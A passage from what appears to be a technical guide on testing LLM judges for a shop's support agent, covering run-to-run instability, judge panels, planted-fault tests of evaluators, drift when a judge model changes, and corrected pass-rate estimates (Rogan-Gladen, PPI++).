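In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict for that pair. About half of the tasks had almost no variation, and the rest averaged 23.6%. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and setting it to zero reduced the rate to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

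These rates are probably higher than a typical team would see. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, and he shuffled the order of the responses between calls, so some of the changes may reflect position bias. But newer models' verdicts also change between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) fixed the model version, set the temperature to zero, and ran four judges ten times each on one cloud platform. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

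Such changes mostly cancel out in an average. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts, yet the set of top models was the same in all ten runs. Suppose ten of the shop's 200 replies are so borderline that the judge passes each one half the time. The pass rate would then typically move by less than one point between runs, but the verdicts on those ten replies would be no use for deciding about any one of them.

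Taking the majority of several calls makes a verdict more stable. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 calls to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. But the majority can still be wrong, and if the judge errs in most calls, adding calls makes the wrong verdict more likely. For example, if a judge wrongly passes "a month" as a deadline in 80% of calls, a majority of three passes it 90% of the time and a majority of 11 passes it 99% of the time.

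The shop can run its judge three times on each of the 100 tuning replies and count how many verdicts change. If few do, one call per reply is enough. Otherwise, it is worth reading the replies whose verdicts changed before paying for more calls, because they often reveal a gap in the rubric.

### Panels of different judges

If one judge's errors are consistent, a panel of different models might correct them. That works to the extent that the models make different errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. He estimated the panel's number of independent votes from the average correlation r between the errors of any two of its k judges:

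effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. On this dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

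Kohli used the same labels to pick the best judge and to score it, which a team without labels couldn't do. He also notes that earlier work favoring panels compared them with their average member, which a panel usually beats. The shop has labels, so it can pick the best judge on its 100 tuning replies and spend the money it would have spent on eight others on more labeling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found small gains from panels, which were 2% to 15% more consistent than their best member. Having copies of one model debate usually reduced consistency.

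Disagreement within a panel of judges can help decide which verdicts people should review. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) report in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that majority votes were wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks. They ranked the items by a risk score that combines the panel's uncertainty, mismatches between judges, and changes in the verdict when the prompt changes. Keeping only the half with the lowest risk lowered the error rate from 23% to 6% on one benchmark and from 34% to 20% on another. Judges can all make the same mistake, so reviewers should also read a few unanimous verdicts.

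### When people disagree

All of these tests treat human labels as correct. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues that the labels are too unreliable for that and that researchers should instead test whether a judge is consistent with itself. In its experiment with 20 graduate students, one person compared two answers and another compared the same answers in reverse order. Their preferences differed on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. The most consistent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its preference on 25.0% of the hard pairs.

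The comparison between people and models is uneven because the experiment gave the two orders to different people. The human figure therefore measures disagreement between people, while the model's figure measures its disagreement with itself. The hard pairs also came from a single model, and the two outputs in a pair were often about equally good. Consistency is a weak substitute for accuracy because a model can repeat the same bias, as Qwen 3 8B did with its position bias. The paper reports that more consistent models were also more accurate on two established benchmarks, but measuring that accuracy required the benchmarks' labels, some of them human.

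Human disagreement also varies widely with the task and the instructions. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so noise in the human ratings could hardly explain the judges' errors. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether responses broke a specific rule and agreed on 88.9% of 90 items, with a kappa of 0.76. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* used finer categories for how far a chatbot had revised its claim, and the two experts had a kappa of only 0.54. The judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52. Merging four categories into two raised the judge's kappa to 0.67, which suggests that the categories caused much of the difficulty.

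A judge that matches human agreement may still be no better than one person, because the comparison depends on how the labels are combined. Suppose three people and the judge are each right 85% of the time, independently. Two people will agree with each other on about 75% of items. The majority of the three is right 94% of the time, so the judge will agree with it on about 81%. The judge seems to beat the people although it is only as accurate as each of them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this overstatement of the judge's performance in tests on code summaries and descriptions of code changes, mainly on items where the raters disagreed. A fairer test compares both the judge and the third person with the combined label of the other two people.

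Errors in the human labels can also lower a good judge's measured scores. If the shop's staff mislabel 5% of replies at random, they will call 7 of the 140 correct replies incorrect and 3 of the 60 incorrect replies correct. A perfect judge would then fail only 57 of the 64 replies labeled "incorrect", for a measured specificity of 0.89. Before counting the 32 disagreements with the staff as the judge's errors, someone should check those replies against the order record again. The same person should also recheck some of the 168 agreements, because correcting just the disagreements can only raise the judge's scores.

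For refunds, the policy and the delivery date settle most disputes, but helpfulness is more open to interpretation. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that many items have several defensible ratings, depending on how a rater reads the instructions. If two careful reviewers still disagree about whether a reply is helpful after discussing the rubric, forcing a single label would penalize the judge for a choice that one of them also made. The shop can instead record both labels as acceptable and count the judge as wrong only if it returns neither. If the rubric has only two labels, either one would count as correct, so the shop can leave the reply out of the accuracy figures and report how many such replies there were.

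## Building and testing a suite of evaluators

A correctness judge that agrees well with the staff still checks only whether a reply offers the right remedy. It won't detect a double payment or a missing returns link. The shop needs several evaluators, and it can choose them by looking at how its agent actually fails.

### From failures to evaluators

In error analysis, people read trajectories, note what went wrong in each, sort the notes into failure types and count them. *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, recommends using about 100 varied trajectories. A person should annotate at least 30 before a language model suggests any failures, because early suggestions can bias the annotator. Reading can stop when new trajectories no longer add failure types or change the existing ones. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) warns against having a model invent the list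 of failure types. A model would probably list rudeness and made-up policies, but not the omission of a link that this shop's agent tends to leave out.

Suppose the staff read 100 of version A's trajectories and find these failures:

| Failure type | Runs | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the store-credit deadline | 14 | Adds it to the agent's instructions, then writes a judge |
| Offers a remedy the policy forbids | 9 | Uses the correctness judge |
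| Leaves out the returns link | 7 | Writes a code evaluator |
| Asks for an order number it already has | 6 | Fixes the bug and writes no evaluator |
| Claims an action that never happened | 3 | Writes a judge |
| Pays twice | 1 | Writes a code evaluator |
| Sounds curt | 1 | Leaves tone to occasional human review |

The choice of evaluators also depends on how severe each failure is and how much work it takes to detect. Double payments are rare, but they cost money and a few lines of code can detect them. A judge for tone would need labeled examples and regular upkeep, which is hard to justify for one curt reply. *AI Evals* advises fixing gaps in the agent's instructions first and saving judges for failures that persist. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, so the team should also add checks for severe failures that it can foresee but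 hasn't yet seen.

The resulting suite has two code evaluators and three judges:

| Evaluator | Kind | What it reads | When it fails a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Code | Tool calls and database changes | A payment is missing, wrong, repeated or made before the eligibility check |
| Link | Code | Reply and order record | The customer must send something back and the reply has no returns link |
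| Correctness | Judge | Request, reply and reference answer | The remedy, amount or deadline conflicts with the reference |
| Claims | Judge | Reply and tool results | The reply mentions an action or promise that the results don't support |
| Helpfulness | Judge | Request, reply and order record | The decision, next step or deadline is missing |

### A small labeled set for each evaluator

Before using an evaluator, the team can run it on a small set of examples with known labels. Phoenix's *Creating a New Built-in Classification Metric*, a guide for contributors to the library, recommends 30 to 50 synthetic examples per evaluator. These should include two to four examples for each type of failure and each type of success, and cover at least two categories of edge case. The target is an accuracy above 80%.

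A set this small can expose a broken prompt or swapped labels within minutes, but it gives only a rough idea of the error rate. If an evaluator gets 41 of 50 examples right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 69% to 90%. It could score that 82% by passing all 25 sound examples and missing 9 of 25 faulty ones. Results for a single failure type are even less reliable. With three examples, an evaluator that catches only half of such failures has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

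Testing an evaluator on more examples gives a more precise estimate of its catch rate. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 evaluators at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The team wrote between 12 and 79 examples of severe failures for each evaluator, and the final versions caught all of them. With 12 examples, that result is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. With 79, the lower limit rises to 95.4%.

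Synthetic examples also can't show how common a failure is in live traffic, or how an evaluator handles borderline cases that nobody thought to write. The shop needs human labels on ordinary replies to answer those questions.

### Planting one fault at a time

Programmers have planted known bugs in working software for half a century to check whether their tests detect them. The shop can test its evaluators in the same way by changing one thing in a correct run and seeing which evaluators flag it. It edits the text to create a fault in the reply. To create one in a tool call, it replays the altered calls on a fresh copy of the database so that the later results are consistent with the change.

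The evaluator must also see the original run. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, counts a planted defect as caught only if the judge flags the altered step but not the untouched one. Without that rule, an evaluator that failed everything would get a perfect score, as the Llama judge in Mohammadi's test nearly did.

Suppose the shop makes each of these changes to 20 sound runs in which a customer returns a kettle for store credit. The table gives the number of runs that each evaluator passed before the change and failed after it.

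| Change | Payment | Link | Correctness | Claims | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues the credit twice | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promises a card refund on day 45 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Adds "I've also canceled your other order" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Leaves out the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Leaves out the returns link | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Links to a page that no longer exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
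| Rewords the reply without changing its meaning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The suite has a gap, since no evaluator caught the dead link. The link evaluator is redundant, because the helpfulness judge caught every missing link too. Making the link evaluator open the page as well would solve both problems, because it would then catch dead links, which the rest of the suite misses.

The correctness and claims judges both catch forbidden refunds, but the claims judge also catches invented actions, so the shop should keep both. The claims judge still misses about half of the invented actions. Testing it with several wordings would show whether it detects the problem or only one phrase, as happened with the invented promises in Mohammadi's test.

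A table like this can reveal gaps only for faults that somebody planted. The team would have missed the dead link if it had tested only the failures in its first 100 trajectories.

### Rewordings that should change nothing

The test in the last row of the table checks for the opposite error. "You have until May 16 to accept store credit" and "Store credit is available through May 16" give the customer the same information, so the verdicts should match. The helpfulness judge gave different verdicts on 4 of 20 such pairs. The team should first run the judge several times on the original replies, because some verdicts change between runs even when the reply is the same.

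*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool from the RAND Corporation that generates such tests, and uses it to test four judges. On two of three benchmarks of single texts, the judges did worst when only the spacing or indentation had changed. Each benchmark had only ten texts, so this result suggests a weakness but doesn't measure it reliably. The tool compares each verdict with the expected label, not with the judge's verdict on the original text. A judge that makes the same mistake before and after a rewording therefore fails the test, even though the rewording had no effect.

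Whether a change is harmless depends on the evaluator. Turning a paragraph into bullet points shouldn't affect a correctness score but might reasonably affect a score for professional style. *MAWILE* (2026), a workbench for testing judges, therefore specifies where each type of edit applies and how it should affect the verdict.

*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) used a language model to design tests for five particular evaluators instead of using a fixed list. A model panel then checked whether each test suited the evaluator, whether the edited text contained the intended change, and whether the score changed as expected. About 19% of the proposed tests didn't suit the evaluator. Among the rest, 29% of the edited texts didn't contain the intended change. A person at the shop should read the edited replies before blaming an evaluator, especially since no human checked the panel's verdicts in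 *SANE*.

The tailored tests were more informative than the RAND tool's fixed tests for faithfulness, the only quality on which the researchers compared the tailored tests with human labels. The tailored tests ranked 11 judge models in nearly the same order as a human-labeled benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.10 for the fixed tests.

### How planted faults differ from real ones

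A suite that catches planted faults may do worse on an agent's own mistakes. Mohammadi also let a language model run the simulated support desk for 60 requests. Code checks found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The judge that read every step caught 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. The seven it missed ended with a reply that sounded as if the request had been resolved, which the planted versions never did. The shop should add missed failures like these to its test set as reviewers find them.

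Faults can also go unnoticed because no test case triggers them. If every request in the dataset arrives within 60 days of delivery, an agent that no longer applies the 60-day limit will pass every evaluator. To find such gaps, a team can plant the fault in the agent instead of the output. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) tested 1,084 altered versions of ten agent systems, made by changes such as removing a restriction on a tool. The best of the ordinary test suites scored 0.72 for detecting changes in how the agents worked together and 0.56 for detecting forbidden tool calls, where 1 would mean catching every fault.

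However, a pass on an altered agent can be correct. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), some agents recovered from a planted tool bug by working out the correct value from the conversation, and others noticed the bad result and transferred the customer to a person.

### Combining five verdicts

Suppose each of the five evaluators wrongly fails 5% of sound outputs, and their errors are independent. A sound output then passes all five with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so about 23% of sound outputs fail at least one. To keep the total at 5%, each evaluator could wrongly fail only about 1% of sound outputs.

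MagicSchool had this problem on a larger scale. Before the team revised them, at least one of its 21 evaluators flagged 2,086 of 2,482 synthetic test cases, or 84%. Rohlfs and colleagues judged 99.4% of the 4,002 flags to be false. If the evaluators had flagged cases independently at their individual rates, 87% of cases would have had a flag, so overlap did little to reduce the number of flagged cases. Two evaluators, for shallow answers and AI-style writing, produced about 61% of the flags.

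The team then softened many of the rubrics and chose a judge model for each evaluator. It also set most evaluators to run the same judge several times and flag a case only if every run failed it. Total flags on the benchmark fell to 88, while real ones rose from 24 to 43. The team had tuned the evaluators on those same cases, so the evaluators may raise more false flags on new ones. One lenient run is also now enough to let a bad output through, and the synthetic severe cases don't show how often that happens with milder failures.

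Correlated errors reduce the share of sound outputs that fail. If the shop's five evaluators always wrongly failed the same outputs, only 5% of sound outputs would fail, compared with 25% if no two evaluators ever wrongly failed the same one. But correlation also makes one evaluator a poor backup for another. Two judges that each catch 80% of forbidden refunds together catch 96% if their misses are independent, but only 80% if they miss the same ones.

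Judges built on related models are more likely to share errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, the errors of 21 judge setups had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Those judges all answered the same question, so the shop's three judges may share fewer errors because they answer different ones. Even so, judgments on different questions can be linked. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), judges' scores for different qualities of an essay were more correlated than the essays themselves explained. The effect was about as strong as in the human raters most prone to it. Instead of assuming how much its judges' errors overlap, the shop can count how many of the replies its staff labeled sound fail at least one evaluator.

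The method of combining the verdicts matters too. Here is how three methods treat two faults from the planted-fault table:

| Method | Credit issued twice | Returns link missing |
|---|---|---|
| All five evaluators required | Fail | Fail |
| Average with equal weights | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Payment, correctness and claims required, the others reported separately | Fail | Pass, with the missing link reported |

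The average makes a missing link look worse than a double payment because two evaluators detect the missing link and only one detects the double payment. Different weights could fix this example, but they would need revising whenever the overlap between evaluators changed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* also points out that a weighted sum assumes each criterion contributes independently. But a clear deadline doesn't help a customer if the remedy it applies to is wrong.

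*AI Evals* prefers the share of outputs that pass every check, with the result of each check also available. It also suggests separating the checks that should block a release from those whose failure the team can tolerate. With three required evaluators instead of five, as in the last row, the share of sound outputs that wrongly fail drops from 23% to 14%.

A suite that requires several checks can still be too lenient. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports that a pass mark applied to judges' scores let through more responses than the same pass mark applied to reference labels. This can happen when judges wrongly pass more criteria than they wrongly fail.

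### When an evaluator changes

Two scores are comparable only if the same evaluator produced them. Suppose version A scored 75% with the old correctness judge, and version B scores 70% after the shop upgrades the judge's model. The shop regrades A's stored replies with the new judge, and A gets 64%. B is therefore 6 points better than A, not 5 points worse. At Langfuse's prices, rerunning the three judges on 200 replies would cost between $6 and $60. The shop can regrade a version only if it has kept the replies, tool results and database changes. It should store the new results next to the old ones, each with its evaluator version.

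Upgrading a judge model can change its scores sharply. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade of one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had earlier and later models review the same conference papers with the same prompt. The share of papers rated for acceptance fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5, and by 53 between two Gemini models. Telling the models to accept about 30% of papers didn't help, and the gap between the two Opus versions was then 79 points. Part of the cause was the text the models wrote before giving a rating. When Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had models rate the remaining text, replacing the older Opus reviews with the newer ones lowered the acceptance share by 35 points.

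Newer judges aren't always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that Qwen 3.6 scored research proposals more leniently than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on a fixed set of outputs, using about 200 calls, before relying on it:

| What changed | Sign | Response |
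|---|---|---|
| The scale | Scores shift, but the order of the outputs holds | Adjust the threshold |
| The order | Outputs trade places more than when one version runs twice | Score the old outputs again |
| The resolution | Most outputs get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

A judge that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" has no threshold to adjust, so the shop would have to rescore the old outputs in the first case too. A small test can also understate the change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two versions put 12.5% of the proposals in the test set on opposite sides of the threshold, compared with 33% in the full collection.

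Edits to the prompt or rubric need the same treatment, and changes to the software that runs the model may too. Mohammadi ran the same reply-only judge on a newer version of that software, and it repeated only 289 of its 400 decisions. Adding a sixth required evaluator can lower the pass rate without any change to the agent, so the shop would have to run it on the old outputs too. *AI Evals* suggests retiring evaluators that everything passes, especially expensive ones. It is worth testing such an evaluator on the planted faults first, in case it has stopped working.

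### Telling a changed judge from a changed agent

Providers can update or retire a model without notice, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out. If the pass rate on live conversations then falls from 80% to 70%, the shop can't tell from that number whether the agent or the judge has changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the agent by having the current judge keep grading a fixed set of human-labeled outputs alongside live traffic. A change in the agent can't affect those outputs, so if the judge's verdicts on them change, the judge has changed. In Li's tests, this method detected a silent switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. If the alarms for the agent and the judge go off close together, the method attributes the change to the judge, so a real fault in the agent could go unnoticed until someone grades the recent outputs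 with a trusted judge.

Checking for drift repeatedly with an ordinary significance test causes false alarms. Li ran such a test at the 5% level after every new result, and it raised an alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Li's method uses a test designed for continuous checking, which limits the chance of a false alarm however often the team checks.

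## Estimating the true pass rate from an imperfect judge

Suppose the shop's correctness judge passes 144 of version A's 200 replies (72%) and 156 of version B's 200 (78%). The judge passes some wrong replies and fails some right ones, so neither figure is the share of correct replies. If the team knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true pass rate from the judge's pass rate.

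### Correcting the pass rate

The judge passes a reply either because the reply is correct and the judge recognizes that, or because the reply is incorrect and the judge misses the error. If θ is the true share of correct replies, then

expected pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

On the shop's 200 human-labeled replies, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. If 70% of version A's replies are correct, the judge should pass 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.72 of them. The shop knows the 0.72 and wants the 0.70. Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

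expected pass rate = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

where J is Youden's J, here 0.60. Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ J

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It gives (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.60 = 0.70 for version A and (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.60 = 0.80 for version B.

The raw rates were 2 points too high for A and 2 points too low for B. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with the same error rates as its example. That judge overstates any accuracy below 75%, where there are many wrong replies to pass by mistake, and understates any accuracy above 75%.

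The judge also shrank the gap between the versions from 10 points to 6. A judge with the same error rates on both versions multiplies the true difference by J, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*. They recommend choosing between judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) ÷ 2 and so ranks judges identically. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking five models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest plain accuracy. The simulation drew error rates evenly from 0 to 1, which makes about half the judges worse than guessing, so balanced accuracy's advantage may be smaller among judges a team would seriously consider.

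Dividing by J corrects the size of the difference but adds no evidence that the difference is real. The margin of error grows by at least the same factor, so a difference that could be due to chance before the correction could still be due to chance afterwards.

If the judge passed 95% of a later version's replies, the formula would give an accuracy of 108%, which is impossible. A small excess over 100% can be due to chance, but a large one means that the error rates don't apply to those replies.

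### When the judge's errors change with the version

The corrected gain of 10 points assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both versions. Suppose the measured rates are right for version A, but B's wrong answers are more convincing and the judge catches only half of them. Its specificity on B is then 0.50 and its J is 0.40, so B's true accuracy is (0.78 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. The two versions are equally accurate, and the correction has increased a false gain from 6 points to 10.

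*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives a general formula for this error. The error equals the amount by which the judge's changed error rates shift the new version's observed pass rate, divided by J on the old version. Here, 30% of replies are incorrect and the judge wrongly passes an extra 20% of them. This adds 6 points to the observed pass rate, so the error is 6 ÷ 0.60 = 10 points.

The shop's calibration set contains replies from both versions, but pooling them doesn't solve the problem. The judge caught 42 of the 60 incorrect replies, which could be 27 of 30 for version A and 15 of 30 for version B. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.90 for both versions, A's accuracy would be 77.5% and B's 70%, so the new version would be worse.

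Li measured how often error rates change between real versions, using three judges and 20 pairs of coding-agent versions from public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, on 250 issues. The judges accepted more failed patches from more capable agents. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of the accepted patches may have been good, since the benchmark's tests reject some valid fixes and a stronger agent probably writes more of those. But the problem also appeared on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, where one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalized a procedural habit that the benchmark ignores.

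Regrading a fixed set of labeled outputs can reveal a change in the judge, but not this problem, because the judge hasn't changed and the set contains none of the new version's replies.

### How the uncertainties combine

Even when the error rates do carry over, the shop knows them only roughly. The corrected estimate therefore has three sources of uncertainty: the test replies, the measured specificity and the measured sensitivity. Lee and colleagues combine them as follows:

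variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] ÷ J²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n test replies, s₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ incorrect replies, and s₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct ones. For version A, the three terms in the brackets are

- 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 200 = 0.00101 for the test replies
- 0.30² × 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 60 = 0.00032 for the specificity
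- 0.70² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 140 = 0.00032 for the sensitivity

Their sum divided by 0.36 is 0.0046, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.067. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 83%. An interval calculated from the raw 72% alone would run from 66% to 78%, which looks more precise but ignores the judge's errors. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals of that kind almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the point where the two errors cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. (Their published interval also includes small adjustments for limited samples.)

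Having the judge grade more replies reduces only the first term. Even with unlimited replies, A's interval would run from 62% to 78%, because the shop has only 200 labels to measure the judge with.

Those labels can give a more precise estimate without the judge. If all 200 were for version A's replies, the share that the staff called correct would have a margin of error of 6.4 points, compared with 8.2 for the corrected estimate with unlimited verdicts. A condition that Lee and colleagues derive implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs a J of at least 0.71 before this correction can be more precise than the labels alone. The requirement is stricter when the true pass rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough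 on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improved an earlier form of the method by adding a weight, λ, that depends on how informative the judge is:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabeled replies − judge's pass rate on labeled replies)

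Suppose version B answers 1,100 randomly chosen past requests. The judge grades every reply, and the staff label a random 100, of which they call 75 correct. The judge passes 83 of those 100 (69 of the correct replies and 14 of the incorrect ones) but only 78% of the other 1,000. The labeled replies were probably a little better than average by luck, so the estimate should be lower than 75%. The weight determines how much lower:

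λ = covariance of human and judge verdicts ÷ [(1 + labeled ÷ unlabeled) × variance of judge verdicts]

The covariance is the share of labeled replies that both the staff and the judge passed, minus the product of their pass rates, which is 0.69 − 0.75 × 0.83 = 0.0675. The judge passed 78.5% of all 1,100 replies, so the variance of its verdicts is 0.785 × 0.215 = 0.169. λ is therefore 0.0675 ÷ (1.1 × 0.169) = 0.36, and the estimate is 0.75 + 0.36 × (0.78 − 0.83) = 0.73.

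If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the staff's, λ would be close to 0 and the estimate would stay near 75%. A poor judge therefore does little harm to the PPI++ estimate, whereas it makes the Rogan-Gladen formula divide by a number close to 0.

The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, when 70% of a version's replies are correct, the staff label 100 of them and the judge grades 1,000 more.

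| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Human labels alone | PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 19.3 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 50 |

With a J of 0.60, the 1,000 verdicts improve the PPI++ estimate as much as 52 extra human labels would. With a J of 0.20, they improve it only as much as about three labels would, and the Rogan-Gladen interval covers most of the possible pass rates. The verdicts cost $10 to $100 at Langfuse's prices in either case.

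Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering holds generally. For two-label verdicts and large samples, no standard method using the same data is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. Rogan-Gladen is less precise than even the original form of prediction-powered inference, which fixes λ at 1, unless the judge is perfect.

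They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 10% of the votes as labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen. Each test had only 41 to 49 labels, but a simple interval from those labels alone would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges' J values were between 0.14 and 0.46, and their verdicts seem to have added nothing.

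### Which labels each method needs

Rogan-Gladen needs fewer labels when a team tests many versions. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the shop can measure them once on 100 replies and use them to correct the scores of five versions. PPI++ would need 100 labels for each version, or 500 in total. Reusing one version's labels for another removes the advantage of PPI++. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that λ must then equal 1/J to give an unbiased estimate, which turns PPI++ into Rogan-Gladen. Starting from A's 70% gives 0.70 + (0.78 − 0.72) ÷ 0.60 = 0.80 for B, the same answer as before.

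The methods also respond differently to a change in the mix of replies. Suppose the labeled replies come from an unusually hard month, when only half were correct. Rogan-Gladen still works if the judge catches the same share of errors as usual, because it uses the labeled replies only to estimate the judge's error rates. PPI++ gives a biased estimate, because it assumes that the labeled and unlabeled replies are random samples from the same source. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations where the true accuracy was 50% on the test set and between 25% and 75% on the calibration set.

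The shop's calibration replies answer past requests, but its 200 test cases may include more awkward ones, so to use PPI++ on an experiment, the staff should label a random sample of that experiment's replies. With only 200 replies for each of the two versions, they could also label all 400 and skip the estimation. The methods are more useful for the thousands of replies that nobody has time to label.

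### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler simulated what happens when two models share one calibration. The second model was truly 5 points better, and the judge's J on the first model was 0.30. As the judge became more accurate on the second model, the shared Rogan-Gladen correction became more biased. When the difference in J reached 0.30, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed reliable.

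The paper also includes a test on real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The true labels came from the answer key, and a third of the questions were used for calibration. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in parentheses.

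| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

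In biology, Gemma was better by 4.8 points, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the result was −21.8 points, which also had the wrong sign.

The cause was a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and it passed 69.9% of Gemma's answers overall. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on Qwen assumes that the judge almost never rejects good reasoning, so the formula treats nearly all of the rejected answers as wrong. It also treats many of the accepted answers as wrong, because the judge's specificity on Qwen was only 0.395. The corrected accuracy for Gemma was about 24%, compared with a true accuracy of 76.6%.

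Separate Rogan-Gladen calibrations removed the confident error, but the result was too imprecise to use, even with twice as many labels. PPI++ used the same number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models. It got the sign of the difference right but exaggerated its size, and with Mistral Large as the judge, the PPI++ interval missed the true value.

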